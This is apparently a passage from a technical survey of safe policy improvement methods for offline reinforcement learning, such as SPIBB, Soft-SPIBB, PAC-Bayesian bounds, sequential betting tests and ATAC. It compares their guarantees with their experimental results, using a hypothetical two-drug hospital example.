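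*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies candidate selection and a held-out test to fine-tuning language models. The test computes an upper bound on a safety constraint, usually with the t-test. As in the 2015 algorithm, candidate selection favours models that are predicted to pass the test.

### Letting the policy abstain

Sawarni and colleagues also divide the data into search and test sets, but they use the search set to find patients whose treatment should stay the same. Their method handles one decision per patient, with two possible treatments.

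During the search, a policy may prescribe either treatment or abstain. Abstaining scores the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus, p. In the drug example, the average success rate is 0.65 and prescribing B scores 0.70. Abstaining is therefore worse than prescribing B when p = 0.01, at 0.66, and better when p = 0.10, at 0.75. The bonus applies only during the search, since the test uses only real outcomes.

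The search first uses half of the search data to find the policy with the highest estimated return and all the policies that are nearly as good. It then modifies each of these to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, and uses the other half of the data to choose among the modified policies. The final policy therefore gives definite advice only where the chosen policy and the best one agree.

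The complete procedure repeats this for a list of bonuses, which in the experiments were 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. For each bonus, it replaces abstentions with the baseline's choice and tests the result, returning the first policy that passes. Because the k tests use the same data, each has a failure probability of δ/k. With five bonuses and δ = 0.05, this doubles the number of test patients that a normal bound needs.

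The test bounds the candidate's advantage over the baseline, so patients for whom the two policies agree contribute exactly zero and add no noise. When a policy abstains more often, fewer patients add noise, but the possible gain is smaller.

On synthetic data, Sawarni and colleagues compared their procedure, learning with abstention, with two versions of the 2015 algorithm, one using finite-sample bounds and one using a t-test. They also compared it with a simpler method that tests the policy with the highest estimated return. The simpler method did best with 500 or fewer patients. From 1,000 patients on, learning with abstention improved on the baseline most often and by the largest average amount. Sawarni and colleagues report a mistake rate of at most 5% over all repetitions, but each setting had only 100 repetitions, so the rate could be higher in some settings, say 8%.

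### Certifying without a test set

Setting aside four fifths of the log for the safety test leaves little data for learning. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, use all of the data both to learn a policy and to test it. Their bounds hold for every policy in a family at once, so the bound remains valid even when the algorithm chooses the policy with the best one.

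The approach treats a policy as a random draw from a set of fixed decision rules. In the drug example, the clinicians' policy is a distribution P over two rules, "always A" with probability 0.8 and "always B" with probability 0.2. The penalty for moving from this baseline to a new policy with distribution Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For a new policy that uses only "always B", the penalty is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61.

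One of their bounds states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

R(Q) ≤ min over λ > 0 of [1 − exp(−τλR̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n)] / [τ(e^λ − 1)]

R is the expected cost, here the negative of the success rate, and R̂ is its importance-weighted estimate, with action probabilities below τ replaced by τ. If the lowest upper bound on cost is below the baseline's cost, the user deploys the policy with that bound. Otherwise, the user keeps the baseline and collects more data.

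With 2,000 patients, τ = 0.2 and an estimate of exactly 0.70, the simultaneous bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.55 for "always B". It reaches 0.62 at about 8,600 patients. A held-out test with Hoeffding's inequality reaches 0.62 with about 7,300, including the fifth used for the search. With two drugs and no patient characteristics, there is little to search for, so splitting the data requires fewer patients than a simultaneous guarantee. The case for using all the data is stronger when the family of policies is large.

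Sakhi and colleagues tested the approach on four classification datasets. A simulated logging policy chose a label for each item, and the log recorded only whether that label was correct. An earlier PAC-Bayesian bound did not guarantee improvement in any setting. The bound above usually did, but sometimes failed when the logging policy was close to deterministic. A third bound accounts for the variance of the weights, and its better version guaranteed improvement in every setting.

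These experiments compare PAC-Bayesian bounds with each other, so they don't establish when the approach beats a held-out test. The approach covers only one decision per episode and requires the baseline's action probabilities. The baseline's return also comes from the log, and Sakhi and colleagues treat it as known up to a small error.

### Testing after every patient

A hospital that collects data continuously would like to check the evidence as it arrives and stop once there is enough. Repeating an ordinary test at each check would bring back the kδ problem. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) uses a betting method that controls the error probability over all the checks.

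The method starts with one unit of imaginary wealth and bets on each logged episode. The wealth can never become negative, and the bets must be fair or unfavourable in every environment where the new policy is no better than the baseline. In any such environment, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the hospital can approve the new policy as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

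The natural bet is on X = (w − 1)R, the difference between the weighted and ordinary returns, which averages J(π) − J(π_b). For "always B", X is 4 for each success on B, −1 for each success on A, and 0 for each failure. The bettor can also bet on which drug the next patient will receive, at the clinicians' odds of 80 to 20. These bets earn nothing on average, but they can offset losses on the main bet and so allow a larger stake. The table shows how much each patient's result multiplies the wealth under the best bet on X alone and under the best combination of the two bets.

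| Logged patient | Bet on X only | Bet on X and on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Success on B | 1.129 | 1.129 |
| Failure on B | 1 | 0.789 |
| Success on A | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Failure on A | 1 | 1.053 |

If the two drugs were equally good, the average multiplier in either column would be 1. At the true success rates, the wealth tends to grow. It reaches 20 after about 860 patients with the combined bet and about 2,390 with the bet on X alone.

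Wang proves that 860 is close to the limit for this example. He defines an exponent, K\*, as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the logged data and the distribution that some environment without an improvement would produce, with the same logged action probabilities. Any method with a valid guarantee then needs, on average, at least

ln(1/δ) / K\*

episodes. In the drug example, the closest environment without an improvement is one where both drugs succeed in 62% of patients. This gives K\* = 0.0035 and a minimum of 860. The figure is an average for a rule that waits until it can approve the policy, so it isn't comparable with the 440 patients at which a single weighted test passes about half the time.

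The best bet depends on the true success rates, which the hospital doesn't know. Wang's method estimates them from earlier episodes and starts with cautious bets. He proves that its average waiting time approaches the minimum as δ shrinks toward zero. In his main experiments with δ = 0.001, the median waiting time was between 1.13 and 1.64 times the minimum. In the hardest environments where the new policy was no better, the method wrongly approved it in 2.5% of runs at δ = 0.05.

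K\* is the same for ordinary, per-decision and doubly robust estimates. Wang shows that the corrections in a doubly robust estimator are bets on the logged actions, so a better estimator can bring a method closer to the limit but cannot change it.

Missing actions can make approval impossible with any amount of data. A log without drug C is consistent with C curing nobody. The policy that gives half of the patients B and half C would then have a return of 0.35, below the clinicians' 0.62, so no valid method can reliably approve it, however good C really is. Among 40 random problems with missing actions, Wang found 26 where approval was impossible, including 18 where the new policy was better.

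### The cost of memory

Wang's motivating example is a company that wants to replace a dialogue system using a log of its conversations. The new system might need to remember something the user mentioned several turns earlier. If the new system is deterministic, the log is informative about its final reward only in conversations where the old system made the same choices throughout.

Suppose the old system chose at random among k actions at each of d intermediate steps. When the only reward comes at the end, the average number of episodes required is at least about

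kᵈ · ln(1/δ) / ln(J(π)/J(π_b))

The required data therefore grow exponentially with how long the system must remember. Wang tested this on small artificial tasks, not on real conversations. In one, a cue appears, the logging policy chooses randomly between two actions for d steps, and the right final action depends on the cue. The table gives the number of episodes at δ = 0.001. The last column uses clipped importance weights, as in the 2015 work, and checks the evidence only when the log has doubled.

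| Intermediate steps | Theoretical minimum | Wang's method | Bet on X only | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 60 | 76 | 182 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 151 | 200 | 442 | 4,096 |

The hospital would face the same problem if treatment took five visits and the outcome became known only at the end. Suppose the clinicians' policy still succeeded in 62% of patients and "always B" in 70%. Only one patient in 3,125 would have received B at every visit, and Wang's bound implies that any valid method would need at least 77,000 patients on average. This calculation assumes nothing about how the visits affect one another.

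Assumptions about the environment can reduce the number considerably. Guo and colleagues' method uses one to drop the weights of earlier decisions. Wang calculated that assuming the intermediate actions in his memory task don't affect later outcomes raises the exponent by a factor of 2.4 with one intermediate step and 13 with three, so the waiting time no longer grows with the delay. He then ran the faster method in an environment where the assumption was false and the new policy was no better than the old one, and it approved the new policy in every run.

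## Baseline bootstrapping in small decision problems

Importance weighting assumes nothing about how the environment works, so it needs a lot of data when episodes are long. The common assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process greatly reduces the data needed. In such a process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If there are few enough states and actions to list, an analyst can estimate these probabilities by counting and then calculate any policy's return in the estimated model.

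Whether the assumption holds depends on how the state is defined. If a drug given at the first visit still affects the patient at the third, the state at the third visit has to include that drug.

N(s, a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s in the log. The estimated probability that state s′ comes next is the fraction of those times that it did. Ordinary offline learning finds the best policy in the model built from these estimates, even when N(s, a) is small. If the clinicians gave an unusual drug to only one patient in some state, and that patient recovered, the model will predict that the drug cures every patient in that state, and the learned policy will prescribe it.

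### Comparing policies in every plausible environment

Petrik and colleagues put a margin of error around each estimate. For a log with N(s, a) observations of a pair, the margin is

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln(|S||A|2^|S| / δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next-state probabilities lie within this margin of the estimates for every pair at once. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it can never exceed 2. All the environments within the margins form a set of plausible environments, written Ξ.

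The usual test accepts a new policy if its worst return over the set Ξ is at least as high as the baseline's best. Petrik and colleagues show with a small example why this is too strict. The first decision is well understood, and the new policy gains one more point from it than the baseline. Both policies then face the same uncertain event, worth either +10 or −10, so the new policy earns 11 or −9 and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy, although that policy is one point better in either case.

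Their alternative is to compare the two policies within the same environment and look for the policy whose smallest improvement is largest:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_b) ]

Here J_M is the return in environment M. This approach is called minimizing robust baseline regret. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in Ξ, the solution is therefore no worse than the baseline (ζ = 0).

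The solution may have to choose at random. In another of their examples, two environments are plausible, and the returns are as follows.

| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 1 or 2, with equal probability | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Each action alone fails to improve on the baseline in one of the two environments. Choosing between them with a coin toss gains half a point in both.

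The difficulty is computational. To find the worst environment for a single policy, one can work backwards and pick the least favourable probabilities for each state and action separately. This doesn't work for the difference between two policies' returns. Unfavourable probabilities in a state that both policies visit lower both returns, and whether the gap widens depends on how often each policy gets there and what happens to it afterwards, so one has to choose all the probabilities jointly. Petrik and colleagues prove that even this inner problem, with the new policy fixed, is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in its size. They show that a fast algorithm for it could also decide whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true.

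The problem becomes easy if the outcomes of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then the same in every plausible environment. Their practical algorithm assumes this on the grounds that the baseline produced the data, so its actions are well covered. In a simulated energy-trading task, it gave the best results in most cases, though over only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that the assumption removes all caution when the baseline takes every action some of the time. The clinicians in the drug example do this, since they prescribe both A and B.

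### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues restrict the policies that the algorithm may consider instead of solving the exact problem. Their method, Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), has one main setting, a count N∧. Every state-action pair that occurs fewer than N∧ times in the log goes into the bootstrapped set. For those pairs, the new policy must keep the baseline's probability. The algorithm distributes the remaining probability among the other actions to maximize the return in the estimated model.

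Suppose patients in some state can receive four drugs, the log contains 100 visits to this state, and N∧ = 25. A drug's estimated value is the return the model predicts if a clinician gives it now and follows the current policy afterwards. The probabilities and values come from an example by Laroche and colleagues.

| Drug | Times logged | Baseline probability | Estimated value | New probability |
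|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |

Drugs 1 and 4 are in the bootstrapped set, so they keep their baseline probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining 0.7 all goes to drug 3, which has a higher estimated value than drug 2. Drug 4 has an even higher estimate, but the log contains too few cases of it for the algorithm to raise its probability. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 to 3.0, whereas unrestricted learning would give everyone drug 4, with an estimated value of 4.0.

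The algorithm does this in every state, recalculates the values under the new policy, and repeats until nothing changes. Laroche and colleagues prove that the final policy is the best one in the estimated model among those that obey the copying rule.

SPIBB needs no held-out test set and never returns NSF. In states with too little data, it falls back on the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the baseline probabilities that SPIBB copies must be estimated.

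### The safe-improvement theorem

Under SPIBB, with probability at least 1 − δ, J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_b) ]

V_max is the largest possible absolute return, γ is the discount factor, and Ĵ is the return in the estimated model. The first part is an error term. The second is the predicted improvement, which offsets it. (The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the root, but the proof has it inside.)

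The proof treats the baseline's behaviour on rare pairs as part of the environment. The new policy then chooses only between well-counted actions, each followed by whatever the baseline does until the next such choice. The log contains at least N∧ examples of each of these combined steps, so the margin of error applies to them. Rare pairs don't need accurate estimates, because the new policy and the baseline treat them identically. The proof requires that the baseline produced the log.

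For a fixed V_max, the error term grows in proportion to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. The number of observations needed therefore grows with the square of the horizon, while the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with it.

### How many observations the theorem needs

Before introducing the copying rule, Laroche and colleagues derive a threshold from earlier work by Petrik and colleagues. If every pair occurs at least

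N∧ = (8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

times, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy in the model is within ζ of the best possible, so it is also safe. Take 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, a maximum return of 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is 25.6 and the factor in front of it is 320,000, so the threshold is about 8.2 million observations of every pair. With 100 pairs, the log would need at least 820 million decisions.

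The theorem for SPIBB has an error term twice as large. The term is 0.2 at N∧ = 8.2 million, and reducing it to 0.1 requires N∧ = 32.8 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of two is unnecessary but have not proved it.

The experiments on problems of about this size mostly used N∧ = 10 or 20. With the same δ, the error term is then 181 or 128, although returns only run from 0 to 1. The predicted improvement can offset at most 1 of this. Even with N∧ = 20, the guarantee is only that the new policy loses no more than about 127 points, which a policy that always fails would also satisfy. N∧ would have to be about 328,000 for the error term to fall below 1.

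If N∧ is set to 32.8 million, the theorem holds with a useful ζ, but in any realistic log every pair falls into the bootstrapped set and the algorithm returns the baseline. N∧ = 10 gives a sensible rule for limiting change, but the evidence that it is safe has to come from experiments.

Part of the gap arises because the theorem's bound is loose, as the two-drug example shows. Each patient comes once, so γ = 0 and there is a single state. For ζ = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 25,400 patients on the less common drug, B. A direct calculation with the normal approximation shows that about 85 on B and 340 on A are enough, whatever the two success rates are, so the theorem's requirement is about 300 times too high even in this simple case.

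However, a threshold of 10 is too low. In the earlier case where B is the worse drug, both drugs pass this threshold in a log of 100 patients, so SPIBB prescribes whichever looks better and is wrong in about 20% of logs. With N∧ = 25, B would be in the bootstrapped set, so SPIBB would keep the clinicians' policy.

### A variant without a proof

Laroche and colleagues also tested a looser rule, written Π≤b. For rare pairs, the new policy may assign a lower probability than the baseline does, but not a higher one. In the four-drug example, drug 1 has the lowest estimated value, so its probability drops from 0.1 to 0, and drug 3 receives 0.8 instead of 0.7. Drug 4 stays at 0.2. The estimated value of the state is now 3.2.

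The proof doesn't hold for Π≤b, because the new policy and the baseline no longer treat rare pairs identically. The decision to drop drug 1 is based on ten patients. If clinicians reserve a drug for unusual emergencies and the few logged cases happened to go badly, Π≤b may remove it altogether.

The looser rule still did better in most of the experiments. One reason is that a reasonably good decision-maker tends to avoid bad actions, so an action that is rare in the log is more likely than average to be bad, and dropping it usually helps. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a policy that chose actions at random, the original rule did slightly better.

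### What the experiments found

The first test was a 5 × 5 gridworld with four moves. A move went in the intended direction 75% of the time, and the only reward was 1 for reaching the opposite corner. The baseline policy had a return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a return of 0.6. The researchers generated a log of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, trained each algorithm on it, and measured the resulting policy's return in the true environment. They repeated this 100,000 times and reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

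Performance in the worst 1% of runs matters more for safety than average performance. Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average but did poorly in its worst 1% of runs, at times even with very large logs, because some state-action pairs occurred only once or twice however long the log was, and the learner exploited their lucky outcomes. Π≤b stayed above the baseline in its worst 1% of runs. The original SPIBB rule did slightly less well, and fell slightly below the baseline with a low N∧ and only 10 trajectories.

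The other methods penalized uncertainty directly. A robust method that maximized the worst-case return learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. Another method subtracted a penalty of κ/√N(s, a) from each reward. The theoretical value of κ was about 100, but in the gridworld the method worked at 0.003, behaved like ordinary learning at 0.002, and avoided the goal at 0.004. Both methods are supposed to include a safety test, but it failed every time, so Laroche and colleagues reported their results without it.

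Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with a version of high-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, that was tuned for performance. They tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1 and kept δ = 0.9 as the best compromise between average performance and safety, because δ = 1 had the best average but was very unsafe on small logs. At δ = 0.9 the lower bound has a confidence of only 10%. Under the t-test they used, the margin then changes sign and the "lower bound" lies above the estimate. They also evaluated a range of mixtures on the same test data and took the one with the highest bound, whereas the 2015 algorithm tests a single candidate. SPIBB outperformed this version, which was still nearly safe in the gridworld, but the results don't show how SPIBB compares with the method at 95% confidence.

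The second set of experiments used randomly generated environments with four actions, each leading to one of four possible next states. The baseline's quality varied from nearly random to nearly optimal. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning was safe and performed better than SPIBB, which was too cautious on small logs. When the baseline was 90% of the way from random to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe by the researchers' standard. They consider a normalized score of −0.5 still good in this setting. On that scale 0 is the baseline and 1 is the optimum, so −0.5 means losing a twentieth of the distance between random and optimal performance.

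The best value of N∧ depends on the problem. Laroche and colleagues could see how each value performed because they had the true environments, which a hospital would not have. They also built a neural-network version, SPIBB-DQN, for problems with too many states to count.

### An error budget instead of a threshold

A threshold treats 24 observations and 1 observation alike, and 25 and 25,000 alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any change of policy in a state s as long as

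Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(s, a). Moving probability to or from a rare action uses up the budget quickly, while moving it between common actions is cheap.

Assuming e = 1/√N for simplicity, SPIBB's move of 0.4 in probability from drug 2 to drug 3 in the four-drug example uses a budget of 0.4 × (0.158 + 0.183) = 0.136. With the same budget, Soft-SPIBB first moves the 0.1 on drug 1 to drug 4, because this raises the estimated value most per unit of budget. It uses the rest to move about 0.22 from drug 2 to drug 4. The new probabilities are 0, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.52, and the estimated value is 3.33, compared with 3.0 for SPIBB. About half of the patients in this state would now receive a drug that appears only 20 times in the log.

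Nadjahi and colleagues reported that Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB in both mean return and safety, and they described it as provably safe. Their first proof limits the loss to εV_max/(1 − γ), but it applies only if, according to the model, the new policy's actions are at least as good on average as the baseline's in every state. The algorithms do not ensure this over repeated rounds of improvement. The second proof drops that condition but assumes that uncertainty grows slowly enough along an episode that the average margin of error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the margin at the current one.

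Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that this assumption fails in a very simple case. Suppose that one state leads to n end states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the first state, each end state has about N/n visits, so its margin of error is √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows the margin to grow by a factor of at most 1.05, but with two end states it grows by a factor of 1.41. They also searched the randomly generated environments from the earlier experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and log for which the assumption held at every pair. By then, at least two other papers had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB was provably safe.

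Scholl and colleagues repaired the first proof by adding the condition it needs to the algorithm. Their version estimates the value of each action under the baseline by averaging the returns that followed it in the log, and allows only policies at least as good as the baseline by these estimates. The loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max bounds the return of a single episode. The theorem requires the averaged returns to be independent, but returns for a state-action pair that occurs twice in one episode are not.

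The repaired bound has no 2^|S| inside its logarithm, so it needs less data. With the settings used above, ζ = 0.1 means ε = 0.005, and moving all the probability in a state from one action to another then takes about 2.7 million observations of each action. Scholl and colleagues got their best performance on the random environments with ε = 2 and δ = 1, which corresponds to a permitted loss of 40 on a scale of 0 to 1, with zero confidence.

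They conclude that the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful. The best performer in their two benchmarks was again a heuristic, which counts a change against the budget only when it makes an uncertain action more likely. This heuristic applies the idea behind Π≤b to Soft-SPIBB, and it also has no proof of safety.

### Tighter bounds

The term 2^|S| appears in the SPIBB theorem because the bound has to cover every subset of possible next states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, avoid it by rewriting each transition as a series of two-way splits, so that each bound concerns a single probability. As Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate the result, the error term becomes

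(4V_max / (1 − γ)) · (1 − 2q)

where q is a quantile of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to N∧/2 + 1, taken at the level δ/(2|S|²|A|²). The table compares the two bounds for 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, a maximum return of 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | N∧ needed for an error term of 0.1 | Error term at N∧ = 10 | Error term at N∧ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | 32.8 million | 181 | 128 |
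| Wienhöft and colleagues | 13.3 million | 73 | 63 |

The requirement falls by a factor of 2.5 here. The reduction is larger in bigger problems, about a factor of 40 with 1,000 states, because the old logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states. For a problem with 25 states, the threshold is still in the millions, and the values of N∧ that work in practice still come with no guarantee.

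### Sharing data between similar situations

Engelen and colleagues keep the same threshold, N∧, but try to reach it with less data. In many problems, the analyst knows that several state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. The algorithm can then pool the observations from these pairs, both to estimate the probabilities and to decide whether a pair has passed N∧. The guarantee still holds because merging observations of the same random event creates one larger sample. If all 100 pairs in the 25-state example shared one set of probabilities, the log would need 13.3 million observations in total instead of 13.3 million for each pair.

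They also remove actions that cannot be optimal. For each state, they calculate the best-case and worst-case returns from only the list of possible transitions. If one action's best-case return is lower than another action's worst-case return in the same state, no optimal policy uses the first action, so the algorithm can delete it before looking at any data. A more exact version of this check, based on automated theorem proving, took six hours to examine one state-action pair in the gridworld and could not remove it.

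The researchers compared their methods with SPIBB on five benchmarks, with 1,024 repetitions each. Pooling reduced the data needed for the same performance by more than a factor of 100 in the gridworld and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Deleting actions reduced it by up to a factor of 100, but only in two of the five benchmarks. These reductions depend on whether the analyst's knowledge is correct. If two groups of patients respond differently to a drug but the analyst assumes they respond alike, pooling their records gives a confident estimate that may be wrong for both groups.

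In three of the benchmarks, pooling also made some policies fall further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB, because one bad estimate affected many pairs. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in rock-paper-scissors.

Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss they observed was within the permitted loss ζ. But with δ = 0.05, ζ was about 2,895 in a taxi-driving task. In rock-paper-scissors, it was 41.4 at N∧ = 200 and 19.1 at N∧ = 1,000. Because ζ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N∧, reducing it to one point in rock-paper-scissors would require an N∧ of about 360,000.

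## Improvement guarantees for neural networks and large state spaces

A counting threshold such as N∧ is useful only if the same state occurs many times in the log. Suppose a hospital records ten measurements for each patient and rounds each one to ten levels. That gives ten billion possible states, so in a log of 100,000 patients almost every state occurs once or never. SPIBB would put nearly every state-action pair in the bootstrapped set and return the clinicians' policy. Coarser rounding would raise the counts, but it could put patients who need different drugs into the same state.

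Neural networks avoid rounding because they predict values for new states from similar ones in the log. But they predict values for every action, including actions that nobody took in similar states. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest prediction will tend to pick one whose value the network overestimates.

### Counting similar states

Laroche and colleagues adapted SPIBB to DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm in which a neural network learns the value of each action in each state. For every logged step, DQN trains the network toward a target equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. SPIBB-DQN instead applies the SPIBB copying rule to the next action, which gives the state in the four-drug example a value of 3.0, compared with 4.0 under DQN.

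SPIBB-DQN uses a pseudo-count instead of a count to decide which actions are rare. The pseudo-count of an action in a given state is the sum of max(0, 1 − d) over all logged steps that took that action, where d is the distance between the logged state and the given state. If the log contains four uses of an action at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3, the pseudo-count is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.4.

The researchers tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter, steered by choosing among nine combinations of thrust. The baseline was a partly trained DQN policy with some randomness added. Over 300 runs, with logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, plain DQN did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline's average with N∧ of 1 or more, and on its worst 10% of runs with N∧ of 8 or more. It also improved safely when the helicopter's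 motion was noisier.

These results are encouraging, but no theorem covers them. Laroche and colleagues prove that the modified targets yield the ordinary SPIBB policy when the state space is finite, and the safety proof for that policy uses true counts. Pseudo-counts also depend on the distance measure. Ordinary distance makes sense for a helicopter's position and velocity, but a hospital would have to decide how many years of age to treat as equal to one unit of blood potassium. If it chose badly, the pseudo-count could be high for a patient unlike anyone in the log.

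### Pessimism

Another approach, called pessimism, values a policy by the lowest estimate consistent with the data, so a policy scores well only if the log supports its actions. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, use a simple version for problems where returns cannot be negative. They estimate how often each state-action pair occurs in the log and assign a value of zero to pairs whose estimated frequency is below a threshold b.

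The frequency refers to the state and action together, whereas some earlier methods use only the probability of an action given its state. If a state occurs once in the log and the patient received drug C, the estimated probability of C in that state is 100%, even though it is based on a single patient.

Their main theorem compares the learned policy with any policy that rarely leaves the well-covered part of the log. If the behavior policy is itself such a policy, an improvement guarantee follows. They state it as a corollary for finite state spaces, where b is no larger than the frequency of the rarest pair. With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

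J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − Õ( V_max / (b(1 − γ)³) · ( |S||A|/n + √(|S||A|/n) ) + γᴷV_max / (1 − γ)² )

Here n is the number of logged steps and K is the number of rounds the algorithm spends evaluating each policy. Õ hides a constant and logarithmic factors. In the earlier problem with 25 states and 4 actions, b can be at most 0.01. If the hidden factors equalled 1, reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ logged steps, compared with about 3 × 10⁹ for the SPIBB theorem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee has a worse dependence on the horizon, because they did not design the algorithm for small problems.

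Xie, Cheng and colleagues warn in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that too much pessimism can rule out good policies. It can even rule out the baseline if the baseline's estimate is low where data are thin.

### Relative pessimism

In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoid this by being pessimistic about the difference between two returns. Their method, ATAC, resembles the baseline regret approach of Petrik and colleagues but searches over value functions instead of environments.

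Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A standard identity gives

(1 − γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)) = E[ Q(s, π) − Q(s, a) ]

The average is over states and actions in the log, and Q(s, π) is the average value of the actions π would choose in s. No importance weights appear, but Q is unknown. ATAC replaces it with a candidate function f, called the critic, which it chooses from a class F to minimize

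E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + β · E[ (Bellman error of f)² ]

The Bellman error is the gap between f(s, a) and the expected reward plus the discounted value that f gives to the next state under π. The critic is therefore a value function that makes π look bad compared with the baseline while still fitting the data, and β ≥ 0 controls how closely it must fit. The score of π is the first term, evaluated at this critic.

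The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The true Q has no Bellman error. If it belongs to F, the minimum is at most the true advantage of π. The error term is never negative, so the score is at most the true advantage too.
2. The behavior policy scores exactly zero. When π = π_b, the averages of f(s, π) and f(s, a) are equal, whatever f is.
3. The policy with the highest score therefore scores at least zero, and its true return is no worse than the baseline's.

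In the two-drug example, suppose the log is large enough to give the true success rates. The score of a policy that gives B to a share q of patients is then (q − 0.2)(f(B) − f(A)). The table shows the highest-scoring policy for each of three values of β.

| β | Share of patients given B | Score | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 36% | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.040 | 0.080 |

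At β = 0 the critic does not use the outcomes, so the best choice is to imitate the clinicians. At β = 10, "always B" scores −0.12, which is below the baseline, although its true value is higher. Every row is safe, but a small β gives up most of the possible gain.

A real log is finite, and the guarantee then includes an error term:

J(π_b) − J(π) ≤ O( (V_max / (1 − γ)) · √(d/N) + βV_max² d / ((1 − γ)N) ) + ε

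N is the size of the log, d measures how rich the classes of policies and value functions are, and ε is the error left by the policy search. The bound matters when B is worse, with a success rate of 0.50 against 0.60. Suppose a log of 100 patients shows 0.70 for B. At β = 10 the method again gives B to 36% of patients, which lowers the true return by 0.016. At β = 50 it gives everyone B and loses 0.08. For any β above zero, the method moves some patients to B whenever B looks better, which happens in about 20% of logs of this size, so pessimism here limits the size of the loss but not how often it occurs.

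The proof also depends on what the networks can represent. F must contain the true value function of every policy under consideration. If B harms only patients with kidney disease and no function in F can represent this, the score may exceed the true advantage. The policy class must contain the behavior policy, or there may be no policy that scores zero. Unlike importance weighting, the method does not require knowing the clinicians' action probabilities. The policy search must also succeed, but there is no formal guarantee that it will with the standard optimizer Cheng and colleagues use for neural networks.

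They tested the neural version on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots. On a hopping robot, it beat the behavior policy for almost all values of β, and on one dataset it did so for every value from 0.01 to 10. Absolute pessimism worked only for a narrow range of β. For the main comparison, however, they chose β by trying policies in the simulator.

The results were different on logs produced by people. The behavior policy scored 28.6 and ATAC 2.5 on a door-opening task, and the scores were 86.1 and 0.1 on a task of moving an object. None of the offline methods that Cheng and colleagues compared improved on the behavior policy in these datasets, even with β tuned. They suspect that the policy class did not contain the behavior policy.

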